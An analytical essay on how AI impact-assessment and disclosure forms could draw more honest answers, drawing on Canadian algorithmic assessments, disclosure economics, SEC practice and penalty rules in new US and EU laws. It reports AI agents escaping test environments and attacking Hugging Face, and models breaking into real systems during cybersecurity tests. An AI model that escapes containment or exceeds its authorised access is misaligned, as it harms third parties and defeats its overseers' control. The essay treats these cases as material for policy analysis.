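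The form may become compulsory anyway. The law firm Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template* explains that the Commission would formally adopt a common template and method under the proposed Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. A single compulsory form would let regulators compare answers, but a mistake in it would cause the same omission in every assessment.

CEDPO, a confederation of data protection officers' associations, wanted the board to make clear that a good DPIA takes people who understand the law, the technology and the business, and not just completed fields. CEDPO's members are such people and would benefit from the advice, but Bamberger and Mulligan's comparison of two American departments, in which this expertise matters most, suggests that the advice is right. The draft has a box for the team's roles and responsibilities, but it doesn't require the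 organisation to show what the team knew about the system or whether anyone disagreed with the result.

EU bodies are also getting their own common template. Their data protection officers tried out a draft on a case study at a meeting in June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EDPS and EU data protection officers focus on AI, cybersecurity and compliance*. They discussed necessity, proportionality and risk assessment, all areas where the 79 DPIAs had been weak. An exercise like this can reveal confusing questions before thousands of people have to answer them, but it is less useful for showing what the same officers would write about a real project that their director wanted to launch soon.

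## What do filed algorithmic impact assessments show?

Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) before using software to make or support decisions about people. Like a DPIA, the AIA is a self-assessment, but it converts many of the answers into points, and the total determines the department's further duties. Departments publish both the score and the answers behind it.

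The duty comes from the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019. It covers decisions such as who gets a benefit, a permit or a visa. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision. The secretariat sets management rules for the rest of the federal government and maintains the AIA.

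### How the score works

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. Questions about data carry up to 55 of the risk points and questions about the system's impact up to 52. The rest cover the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. A project's share of the 169 points puts it in one of four levels:

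| Level | Share of risk points | Official description |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little to no impact |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate impact |
| III | 51–75% | High impact |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high impact |

Some duties, such as consulting lawyers, monitoring results and giving people a way to challenge decisions, apply at every level, while others depend on the level. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires peer review for projects at Level II and above, with more demanding review and more human involvement in decisions at higher levels. Under changes proposed in the Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a department with a Level III or IV project would have to give anyone refused a benefit or service a detailed explanation, including how officers had used the system's output.

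Good answers about mitigation can still lower the score. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of the 77), it deducts 15% from its risk score. Suppose an invented project has 48 risk points. That is 28% of the maximum, which makes it Level II. With 62 mitigation points, its score becomes

48 × 0.85 = 40.8

or 24% of the maximum, so the project drops to Level I and no longer needs a peer review. With 61 mitigation points, it would stay at Level II.

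A department that falls one point short therefore has a good reason to revisit its answers. It might add a missing safeguard, which the deduction is presumably meant to encourage, or decide that an existing one deserves a "yes" after all. If the new answers lower the project to Level I, the department also avoids review by an expert who might have questioned them.

Another problem is that the instructions require a department to choose the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't know the answer to a question. This is strict for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but lenient for risk questions, since a risk that nobody has looked into adds as few points as possible.

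### What one department ticked and wrote

Employment and Social Development Canada runs the country's employment insurance. New information about a claim can require the department to recalculate the benefit, and about 300,000 such recalculations arise each year. The department trained a model to predict whether recalculating an older claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It could then close the cases predicted to be unchanged and have officers concentrate on the rest. In the department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, completed on an earlier version of the form, the model scored 30 risk points, which put it at Level I. The same respondent completed the filing's tick boxes, yes/no items and text boxes, though a single filing can't show how departments usually answer.

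The answers in the text boxes are repetitive and, as with the NeurIPS checklist, asking for a reason did not guarantee that one was given. The department answered six different questions with the same two-sentence paragraph about reducing the backlog and "easing the workload on officers". It used the paragraph to describe the benefits it expected, to explain why it had chosen automation, and to explain why the model would have little impact on people's rights, and on their equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy. It used a different sentence about the backlog to explain why the model would hardly affect either people's health or ecosystems.

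The department ticked "Little to no impact" on people's economic interests, but its most revealing answer is also in a text box. There it wrote that the worst case would be a claim "eligible for a higher benefit rate" that the model wrongly marked as unchanged. The government would owe the claimant money, and the claimant might never find out. Officers check a random sample of the claims marked as unchanged and recalculate any claim a client asks about, but most people would ask only if they suspected a mistake.

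The same answer gives the model's accuracy as 90% but doesn't make clear what this measures. It could mean that one in ten of the claims the model would close should stay open. It could also mean that the model finds nine in ten of the claims that are safe to close, in which case the reader can't tell how many it closes by mistake.

Some of the closed answers are hard to reconcile with what the department answered elsewhere on the form:

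| Closed answer | Effect on the score | Answer elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm is not difficult to interpret or explain | No risk points | The system cannot produce reasons for its recommendations |
| The information stays in a closed system, with no connection to any other | 1 mitigation point | The system will interface with other IT systems |
| The department will de-identify personal information | 1 mitigation point | Its method is "Create a primary key" |
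| Automation is partial and supports an officer | 2 risk points | The programme can "close claim recalculations" that the model expects to change nothing |

There may be innocent explanations. For example, the department might be able to explain how the model works in general but not why it classified a particular claim as it did. A primary key, which is a unique label for each record in a database, could replace a person's name, though the answer doesn't mention removing the name. A reader can spot these problems only because the form covers similar topics more than once and because a yes or no is definite enough to conflict with another answer.

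Most of the 30 points came from factual answers, including 18 from questions about data, such as whether the system uses personal information and who collected it. The five ticks for "little to no impact" added one point each. This is a strength of the scoring, since a department would find it harder to slant the facts about its data than its opinion of the impact.

### Room to explain

Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, examined another Canadian filing, for a tool that reads employee reviews. They complained that the form began with subjective yes/no questions "with no opportunity for elaboration", such as whether the stakes of the decision are very high and whether the algorithm will be difficult to interpret. They feared that the form worked mainly as a bureaucratic rubber stamp. The employment department answered "no" to both questions and had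 nowhere to give a reason. But the criticism doesn't apply to the whole form, because the department had a box for explaining each of its impact ratings, and mostly filled it with text about the backlog.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat rewrote the assessment questions in 2025 to fill gaps, clarify their meaning, and examine the effects on human rights and on people with disabilities more thoroughly. According to its *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM*, people consulted for an earlier review had asked for both better assessments and user-friendly questions. These aims can conflict, and the form has since grown from 85 questions to 106.

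The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the new wording, which drops the question about high stakes. The question about interpretability still takes only a yes or no answer, although departments now have to describe the model and explain why they chose it.

Elsewhere, many questions now require a reason whichever way the department answers. One question is whether the training data contain biases that could lead to discrimination. A department that answers "no" must explain how it confirmed this, and one that answers "unsure" must explain why it doesn't know. This is much better than a bare yes/no question because the flattering answer takes as much work as the others. A department that didn't consult the people most affected must also explain why.

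A smaller change in wording may matter just as much. On the old form, the question was what the impacts "will likely be", so the employment department could fairly leave its worst case out of the rating. The question is now what impacts a decision "could have". Beside the rating for rights, departments must now also give the human rights frameworks they assessed, the risks they found and the mitigations in place. A department could still paste in a paragraph about backlogs, but it would be obvious that this didn't answer the question.

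Most questions about the audit trail, the system's record of its own decisions, still require only a yes or no. The employment department earned one or two mitigation points for each "yes" on these questions, so a department one point short of the 15% deduction could easily gain that point here. The form could ask where to find a sample log entry.

### Harm to people left in the queue

In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Tamura and colleagues (2026) studied a second filing, for the system that Canada's immigration department uses for visitor visa applications. The system sorts applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. Only officers can refuse applicants, and they screen everyone, including those the system found eligible, for other reasons to keep them out.

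The system scored Level II overall, but the department rated its impact on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the system makes only positive decisions. Das and colleagues found little in the AIA about which facts the system considers or how the sorting affects processing. The peer review by Canada's National Research Council was more informative. The reviewers identified the model as a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions, and described how the department had trained and tested it. They suggested trying more complex models, and the department replied that it preferred one it could explain. The department would not have needed a peer review if the system had scored Level I.

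Das and colleagues then collected about 3,200 posts from five Reddit forums on immigration to Canada. Only about 5% were in groups specifically about visitor visas. In these posts, applicants guessed at the reasons for refusals and compared waiting times. One pregnant woman needed her parents' help when the baby arrived, but they had already been refused, and she feared that another refusal would hurt their chances later. Das and colleagues argue that the AIA doesn't adequately capture the harm done by waiting and uncertainty.

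The posts can't show that the sorting system caused any of this, because applicants don't know how it handled their files and the delays could just as easily come from a shortage of officers. People who post about their visas are also probably more worried than most. But the argument is plausible even for a system that never refuses anyone, because speeding up some applications can leave the rest waiting longer. The 2025 form partly addresses this. It includes questions about whether being left out of the tool's use could harm anyone, and how serious the effects could be for people the system wrongly overlooks.

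Another document attached to an immigration filing was more useful than the form. Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* reports that the department published its analysis of how a work-permit tool might affect different groups, such as women or older people. Immigration lawyers, who had tried to get such documents before with little success, learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants.

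### Students try three forms

Filed assessments don't show whether completing a form changed anyone's mind. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) tested this with 38 students in an AI ethics course. In teams of three or four, the students played a machine-learning scientist, a product manager and a user representative. Each team completed one of three forms, from the Canadian government, Microsoft or the US Chief Information Officers Council. Half the teams assessed an imaginary general-purpose video chatbot, and the other half assessed the same chatbot used for job interviews.

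Half the students changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent to protect. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale. Several also added worries that matched their form. Five students, all of whom had used Microsoft's form, listed stereotyping as a top concern afterwards, and some who had used the American form mentioned children. The forms had asked about these subjects explicitly, so a question on a form can make people consider a harm they had missed.

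The students complained about both open and closed questions. One wrote that the quality of an answer to Microsoft's mostly open form depended on the "reliability and creativity" of whoever filled it in. Others thought that yes/no questions and checklists hid important distinctions. Several users of the Canadian form couldn't understand the scoring, and one wanted to see which other answers "would result in a lower score". Showing this would help honest teams find out which safeguards matter most, but it would also let dishonest teams choose answers to lower their score.

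Another student noticed that many Canadian mitigation questions, like many on the first HAIP form, asked whether a procedure existed without specifying what it should contain.

The students in the study had only one 80-minute class, a paragraph about an invented product and no real employer. No comparison group discussed the product without a form, so the discussion alone might have changed the students' views. Johnson and Heidari analysed what students thought before and after the exercise, not the quality of the completed forms. The results suggest that a form can prompt reflection, but not that it leads to honest disclosure.

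### Systems with no published assessment

Federal bodies had published only 22 AIAs by August 2024, more than five years after the directive took effect, and nearly half were for systems at the immigration department. Two officials who oversee the AIA told Kaye that quality had improved but still varied. Many early assessments had come from IT departments, whose staff might know little about law or human rights. The officials thought teams with a wider range of expertise did better.

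In November 2025 the government published its first register of federal AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries. They came from 42 organisations, although the government has more than 200 departments and agencies. About a quarter (24.4%) did not specify what data the system used, and many others gave only a phrase such as "internal documents". One border agency tool that flags travellers and goods as high-risk draws on 28 banks of personal data, but its entry contains almost nothing about how officers interpret the flags.

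Completed AIAs were also scarce among the registered systems. The same analysis cites a study of 303 automated tools, of which only 4%, or about a dozen, had a publicly available government assessment. Departments did not necessarily break the rules in the other 96% of cases, because the directive covers only systems that help make administrative decisions, and a department has until a system goes into use to publish its AIA. On the federal register, 86% of the systems are for use by government employees, and 44% are still in development. An internal translation tool would probably not need an AIA, but software that helps an employee decide a benefit claim would.

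Outsiders often can't tell whether a system is exempt or its assessment is missing. None of the register fields that Das and colleagues list records whether the directive applies. Chinook, a tool that immigration officers use to process visa applications quickly, doesn't appear on the register under that name. The department maintains that Chinook is a tool based on Microsoft Excel, not an AI system. If departments had to give a one-sentence reason for not filing an assessment, people could dispute it.

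New York City's law on hiring software requires annual bias audits and makes employers publish the results. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues report that they had students check 391 employers for these results. The students found that 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted the required notice to applicants. Employers have considerable discretion over whether the law covers their software, so a missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

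A filing can also be complete yet tell readers very little. China requires companies to register certain algorithms and answer questions about their risks in short prose. Mehta and colleagues cite two researchers from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, who read the public part of the filing for the "hot search" list on the social media platform Weibo. The two researchers concluded that "an observer with no knowledge of this specific algorithm could guess it". The part that only the regulator sees may be more specific.

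### What differs for frontier developers

Frontier developers are few and well known, so a regulator could list them all and notice at once if one had not filed. The regulator would find it harder to notice if a developer left out a model that only its own staff use. The form should therefore require developers to list all their models above a certain size, including unreleased ones, and explain why any of them has no assessment.

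A higher score also has more serious consequences for a company than for a department. Level II mostly means extra work and perhaps a delay for a department, while a similar result could hold up a company's product as competitors release theirs. The government that wrote the form can also instruct its own departments in ways it can't instruct a private firm.

The biggest difference is that the AIA starts from a particular decision about a known group of people. The employment department knew what its model would do and whose claims it would affect, whereas a frontier developer releases a model that millions of people will use for purposes the developer hasn't thought of. In the classroom study, students assessing the general-purpose chatbot found that parts of every form didn't fit it, and those using the Canadian form were especially likely to notice this.

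Adding up points would also work badly for rare, extreme harms. On the current Canadian form, a system that got the maximum for every question about impact and nothing for anything else would score 52 of 169 points (31%), which is Level II, "moderate impact". A real system with such effects would score points in other sections too, but the example shows how a total can hide the most important answer. On a form for frontier models, answering "the model gives novices substantial help with biological weapons" should put the model in the top level regardless of the total. Answering "We have not tested this" should also put it there until the developer has a result, because under the Canadian rule for unknown answers, skipping the test would get the lowest score.

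## Can any format overcome a reason to conceal?

A developer with an alarming test result would still want to conceal it even if a regulator adopted every improvement described so far, with an explicit answer for each practice, a page reference for each claim and a reason for each score. Sceptics conclude that thin answers come from incentives, and that a better form will only lead companies to evade more convincingly.

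Corporate reporting gives the sceptics some support. Companies listed on American stock markets must describe the main risks to their business in a section called "risk factors". In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates those markets, began to require a summary if the section ran past 15 pages. Companies just above the limit tended to shorten their sections to fall below it, especially if they were sensitive to legal and regulatory risk. Researchers from Deloitte and the University of Southern California reviewed the first 88 reports filed under the new rules and concluded that many companies were struggling to adopt the spirit of the rules, as they recall in *SEC Risk Factor Disclosure Rules* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance).

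### Why silence should give a company away

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of an argument that concealment should be self-defeating. Suppose every developer knows how its model scored on a safety test, any score from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and customers pay more for a model they believe is safer. A developer can publish its score or stay silent, but can't publish a false one.

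If every developer stayed silent, customers would assume the average score, 50, so any developer above 50 would gain by publishing. Customers would then realise that the silent developers had scored below 50 and would assume 25, which would give developers between 25 and 50 a reason to publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

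Frontier developers plainly don't behave like this. Unravelling can stop early for at least three reasons, and small changes to the example show how much each one matters:

| Why unravelling stops | Change to the example | Developers that stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is costly | Publishing costs a developer as much as losing 10 points | Those scoring below 20 |
| Readers don't notice omissions | Half the customers ignore the silence and assume 50 | Those scoring below 33 |
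| Readers don't know what the firm knows | A quarter of developers never ran the test, and customers can't tell which | Those that ran it and scored below 33 |

The cut-off is the score t at which a developer does equally well by publishing or staying silent. In the second row, the inattentive half of customers assume a silent developer would score 50, and the other half assume the silent group's average, t/2. So t = ½ × 50 + ½ × t/2, which gives 33.3. In the third row, 50 of every 100 developers are silent. Customers expect the 25 without a score to average 50, and the 25 with scores average 16.7. The silent group therefore averages 33.3, so a developer with that score gains nothing by publishing it.

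All three problems affect frontier AI. A published failure can help a rival or someone suing the developer, few people read the forms closely enough to spot a missing topic, and outsiders often don't know which tests a developer has run.

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the second problem in a laboratory game. A sender had private information and could show it to a receiver or withhold it. Senders showed good news and withheld bad news, and how much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react. Those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of AI forms rarely get that feedback, because results that companies withhold usually stay withheld.

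### Turning an omission into a statement

An article on the economics website VoxEU about voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". A form's format can help with this. Readers of a ten-page report will notice that it omits the success rate of attacks on a model's safeguards only if they think to look for it. A table with a row for that rate and a column for each developer lets anyone see the omission as an empty cell.

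Format can also help with the third problem. A form could offer three answers: "Here is our result", "We have a result but are not disclosing it" and "We have not run this test". A developer with a bad result can still choose the second, but readers will then know that a result exists. If it claims not to have run the test, an employee or a document could expose the lie. On an open form, the same developer could hide the result by writing about something else.

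Nobody has tested these three options on AI companies, and they would not reduce the harm a company risks by disclosing. They might also make some companies less willing to take part. On a voluntary form, a developer that dislikes a question can decline the whole questionnaire, as four of the nine companies in the 2026 AI Safety Index did. The Future of Life Institute named them, so the public could at least see which companies had not responded.

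### Readers who write back

A reader who notices a gap can ask about it. SEC staff, for example, regularly review companies' filings and send "comment letters" questioning passages they find inadequate. The company has to reply, and the SEC later publishes the correspondence.

In *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters*, Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018) studied companies that had not received a comment letter. These companies changed their risk factor disclosures more in the following year if the SEC had questioned the disclosures of the industry leader, a close rival or many of their peers. After a letter to the industry leader, they also wrote more about risks specific to their own business, which made them less likely to receive their own letter about risk disclosures.

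This evidence is closer to the position of AI developers than the evidence from students or scientists, because the respondents are companies whose lawyers review every sentence. But the comparison is not randomised. The SEC may question an industry leader just as the whole industry's risks are changing, in which case the leader's rivals would have rewritten their text anyway. A more specific answer is also not necessarily more accurate.

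If the effect is real, it should suit frontier AI well, because the field has only a handful of developers and they watch each other closely. A regulator could send one of them a pointed question, publish it, and expect the others to prepare an answer. Anthropic's one-sentence answer on information security would have been a good first subject for such a question.

Follow-up questions take up the reviewer's time as well as the company's. Mayew (2020) examined SEC letters that asked about companies' dealings with countries the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism. When a letter raised this topic, the staff were more likely to have missed an error in the company's accounts. The study found no such effect for letters about other risk factors, so questions about risk do not always distract reviewers. But a regulator with a small staff should be careful about adding topics just because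 they are in the news.

### When the reader has a subpoena

A company can also give a minimal answer to a reader with legal powers. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. At the end of September, the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, and the state sued in November.

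The department alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is right, a legal demand drew much the same kind of answer as the OECD's voluntary form. But this is one side's account, and a prosecutor has reason to describe a reply as inadequate. Johnson (2026) reported the allegations in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* while the news site CyberScoop was still seeking OpenAI's comment.

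The complaint also states that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a fact that a public relations team would be unlikely to volunteer. Kolt and colleagues had wanted developers to report near misses of this kind routinely. The investigation seems to have produced the number but not the details behind it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, also began investigating. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, linked the investigation to scrutiny of security incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had not previously disclosed. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the agency issued formal demands in October. According to Curi's anonymous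 source, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, and the agency planned to make executives testify.

If FTC staff asked for a company's marketing along with its incident records, they could compare what the company told customers with what its engineers knew. A self-assessment form gives them one more public statement to check. "We take safety seriously" would be almost useless for this purpose, but staff could check a claim such as "Outside testers finished their work before launch" against the testing and launch dates.

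### Penalties for false answers

Unravelling depends on companies being unable to lie, which in practice means that lying must be risky. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. A material falsehood is one important enough to affect a reader's judgement. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The rule exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

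The fine is at most $1 million per violation, only the attorney general can sue for it, and it applies only to large developers. A California Assembly analysis shows that an earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million and had no good-faith exemption. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. If that company expected a one in ten chance of being caught, the expected fine would be $100,000, which may be much less than the cost of delaying a launch. The damage to its reputation could be far greater than the fine.

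New York has copied most of California's rule. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that its amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives the state's financial regulator broad power to write detailed rules. The EU's AI Act goes further on penalties:

| Law | What can lead to a fine | Size of the fine |
|---|---|---|
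| California's SB 53 | A materially false or misleading statement, or failing to publish a required document | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Failing to report, or giving inaccurate information | Starting at $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information when it asks | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

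The word "incomplete" in the EU law matters because the easiest way to conceal a bad result is to leave it out. The National Law Review quotes the original RAISE Act as also banning misleading omissions from required documents, but New York has since replaced that text. Under SB 53, an omission can still be unlawful if it makes the rest of a statement misleading or leaves the required report without one of its listed topics. But the law requires "summaries" of risk assessments and does not specify how detailed they must be.

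A more specific form would make these penalties easier to apply. If a company reported a miss rate of 3% but its own records showed 9%, a prosecutor could prove the statement false, but would find it hard to disprove "our filters perform strongly".

### Do penalties make answers vaguer?

Company lawyers prefer the vague sentence for the same reason. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the law's rule on false statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, since silence is probably safest.

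Risk factors in corporate filings suggest the worry is justified. US law protects companies from some lawsuits over predictions that turn out wrong, provided they warned investors properly. Longer and less specific risk factors have been more likely to pass this test in court, and SEC staff have been less likely to question standardised ones. A lawyer who knows this will recommend a long list of warnings that could apply to any company. These findings are correlations, though, and generic language may be more common at companies with less to hide.

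However, the tests in *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures* suggest that investors learned something from the compulsory sections. Liability may have made companies' warnings duller, but they still seem to have contained some useful information.

Companies usually respond to this problem by asking for more protection. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* reports a proposal from the law firm Jones Day to let investors win a lawsuit over a forward-looking warning only if they prove that managers didn't believe it or left out facts. Norges Bank Investment Management, which invests Norway's oil fund, wanted companies to explain their particular exposure to shared risks and what they planned to do about those risks. The two requests are compatible if the protection depends on specific answers. For instance, an AI law could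 exempt an honest estimate from penalties only if the company stated its method and range, and could treat "performs strongly" as no answer.

### Reporting without punishment

Aviation goes further by protecting people who report their own mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects accounts of errors and near misses from American pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA removes the names before sharing anything. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents. NASA is probably easier to trust because it doesn't enforce the rules.

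In 2001 Denmark made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers, promised to keep the reports confidential, and stopped punishing the mistakes they disclosed. A controller who did not report could still face a penalty. Reports to the country's air traffic service rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Many of the new reports were probably minor. Denmark also introduced the duty and the protection together, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

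AI developers would probably respond less strongly to a promise of immunity than pilots do. A pilot who admits to misreading an altitude mainly fears losing a licence, and a promise not to take it away removes most of that fear. A company that admits to losing control of its agents also fears how its investors, customers and competitors will react. Anonymity is also harder to provide. California's emergency services office must publish an anonymised summary of serious AI incidents every year from 2027, but most readers would recognise the Hugging Face attack even if the summary left out OpenAI's name.

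SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential by exempting them from the state's public records law, but it doesn't waive penalties for what they reveal, as aviation's rules do. A waiver for honest mistakes might produce more reports. Waiving penalties for a company that knowingly skipped a safeguard would be unwise, and aviation's rules exclude deliberate violations for the same reason.

Individual employees are a closer match for pilots. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing staff responsible for handling serious safety incidents for reporting certain dangers or violations to the authorities with reasonable cause. An engineer in such a role who knows that an answer on the company's form is false therefore has some protection in reporting it. The more definite the answer, the easier it is for the engineer to be sure it is false.

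### Public or confidential answers

Bogen and colleagues note that companies' public accounts of risk management typically contain less detail than their internal records, and doubt that public reporting is enough by itself to ensure good practice. Confidential filing removes some of the reasons for vagueness, since rivals and journalists won't see the answers. But most of the people who might notice an omission won't see them either, so if the one official responsible for a report is too busy to check it, nobody else can object.

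In California, large developers publish reports on the models they release, and every three months they send the emergency services office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The Assembly's analysis shows that the internal assessments were originally going to be public too. Keeping them confidential may make the summaries more candid, but it prevents outsiders from seeing them. Internal use has since become more worrying, because the July attack came from models that OpenAI was still testing.

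A form could include both a public and a confidential answer to the same question. For example, a developer would publish the number of times it had lost control of an agent, and give the regulator the date, cause and log entry for each incident. The regulator would then confirm that the public number matched the confidential list. SB 53 already has a similar rule for redactions. A developer that redacts part of a published document must normally describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator can then compare the two versions, but only once someone has decided to investigate.

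### What a form can do by itself

A better form can fix most unintentional failures. A policy officer who misread a question, forgot another team's test or had no box for an awkward risk will give a fuller answer when the form makes that easy. A better form can also make deliberate gaps visible to everyone, and some companies will fill them to avoid embarrassment. Journalists and customers can apply that pressure without legal powers.

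If a company is willing to leave a gap in the form, someone must be able to send it back and make the company wait. The law listed what the US State Department's privacy assessment had to contain, but the department still produced only a page and a half. Deterring false answers requires a reader who can see internal records and impose a penalty larger than the benefit of lying. Outside auditors can fill part of this role, and WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that the state has enacted the two auditing bills that OpenAI supported.

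A developer that has never looked for a danger presents a different problem, because "We have not run this test" may be a complete and honest answer. A better form cannot improve on that answer, and nobody will learn more about the model until someone with the authority to require the test does so.

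## How would one question be rewritten, and the new form tested?

Question 8 of the new HAIP form is "What security measures are used in testing AI systems?" It is a good question to rewrite because tests of a model's dangerous abilities can themselves do damage. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

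The form lists 15 measures to tick, plus "Not applicable" and "Other". A company can also ignore the list and describe its approach in general terms under "Other". An invented company that wants to get the form over with does this and writes:

> Please see the testing section of our Trust Center.

Another invented company ticks all 15 measures and adds:

> Security is foundational to how we evaluate frontier systems. Our layered programme combines isolated environments, rigorous access controls and continuous monitoring, which specialist teams refine as threats evolve.

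Both answers satisfy the form, and both resemble real answers to the version 1 question about secure testing. Anthropic's answer named a section of its Transparency Hub. OpenAI wrote that its test environments "meet high security standards" and mentioned restricted access and audit logging, but gave no model, date or result.

### Six changes to the question

The times below are rough guesses for a developer with well-kept records. The OECD could improve on them using answers to the optional question in its form about the staff time that compliance takes.

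The assessor should first name one model and a start and end date, then ask about every test of that model's dangerous abilities between those dates, including tests run by contractors. A link to a general security page then plainly fails to answer the question. The assessor has to choose the model, since a company would choose the one it tested most carefully. This adds about ten minutes.

Next, the company answers "yes", "partly", "no" or "not applicable" to each measure. The present list needs tidying first. A company with a single sealed-off network could tick at least three boxes for it, and "Network isolation from external access" might mean keeping hackers out or keeping the model in. Eight definite statements would cover most of the same ground:

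1. The test machines could reach no internet addresses except those on a written list.
2. Before testing began, somebody confirmed this by trying to reach other addresses.
3. The test machines had no connection to the systems that serve customers.
4. Only named people could start a test or read its results.
5. A person approved each of the riskiest test cases before it ran.
6. We switched off or simulated dangerous tools, such as live payment systems.
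7. We logged every command that the model ran.
8. We used no real personal data.

The company that ticked every box now has to make eight claims about a particular model, any of which could be false. Somebody will probably have to ask the testing team, which might take an hour. A company can answer "partly" if it sealed off its own machines but not its contractor's.

The company should also give a reason for each "partly", "no" or "not applicable", which exposes anyone using "not applicable" to avoid the question. A "no" can be sensible. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that cybersecurity specialists are debating whether to connect test environments to the internet to learn what models can do in the real world. Giving reasons might take half an hour, which makes "yes" the quickest answer, so "yes" should require extra work too.

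After the company submits the form, the assessor picks two of the "yes" answers at random and asks for an evidence locator for each. If a company answers "yes" to all eight statements and one is false, there is a 25% chance that the assessor picks it. If two are false, the chance of picking at least one is 46%. A company that answered without consulting any records will struggle to give a page number that supports its answer. Finding the two locators might take the company half an hour, and an official would need about as long to read the evidence. The OECD's rules already let it request non-public supporting information, so it would not need a new power for this.

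A genuine document can support a false answer. Before July, Anthropic might well have agreed with the first statement in good faith and cited its arrangements with the testing partner. The second statement would have been more useful, because anyone who tried to reach an outside address would have discovered the open connection.

The question should also require the company to report how many test runs it searched for forbidden connections and how many of those runs contained one. A company that claims "continuous monitoring" may have to enter zero for the runs it searched. CyberPeace's *When the test environment wasn't a test* gives such figures for the Anthropic case. Anthropic audited 141,006 runs and found six (about one in 23,500), across three incidents, in which a model had broken into real systems.

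This result might take an hour to produce if software can search the logs, and far longer if it can't. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that duties to report incidents begin only when a company knows about them, and describes the resources needed to find out. Sampling takes fewer resources but easily misses rare events. A random sample of 3,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have had a 12% chance of including any of the six. The form should therefore accept "we searched a sample" or "we have not searched", and ask for the number searched either way.

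Finally, the company gets 100 words to describe any failure or near miss that the eight statements don't cover. According to CyberPeace, the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. A company could have taken every precaution on the list and still had such an escape. General reassurance would look out of place in this box. Writing the answer might take half an hour, plus time for legal review.

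A company in a hurry could still take five minutes to answer "yes" eight times, report that it searched no logs, and write "nothing" in the last box. But an employee could contradict any of those eight claims, and the company would still have to find evidence for two of them.

### Length and order

The six changes add up to nearly four hours, about as long as the OECD expects the whole form to take. Treating all 31 numbered questions this way would take almost three working weeks. It would be better to rewrite the five or six questions that matter most and keep the others short.

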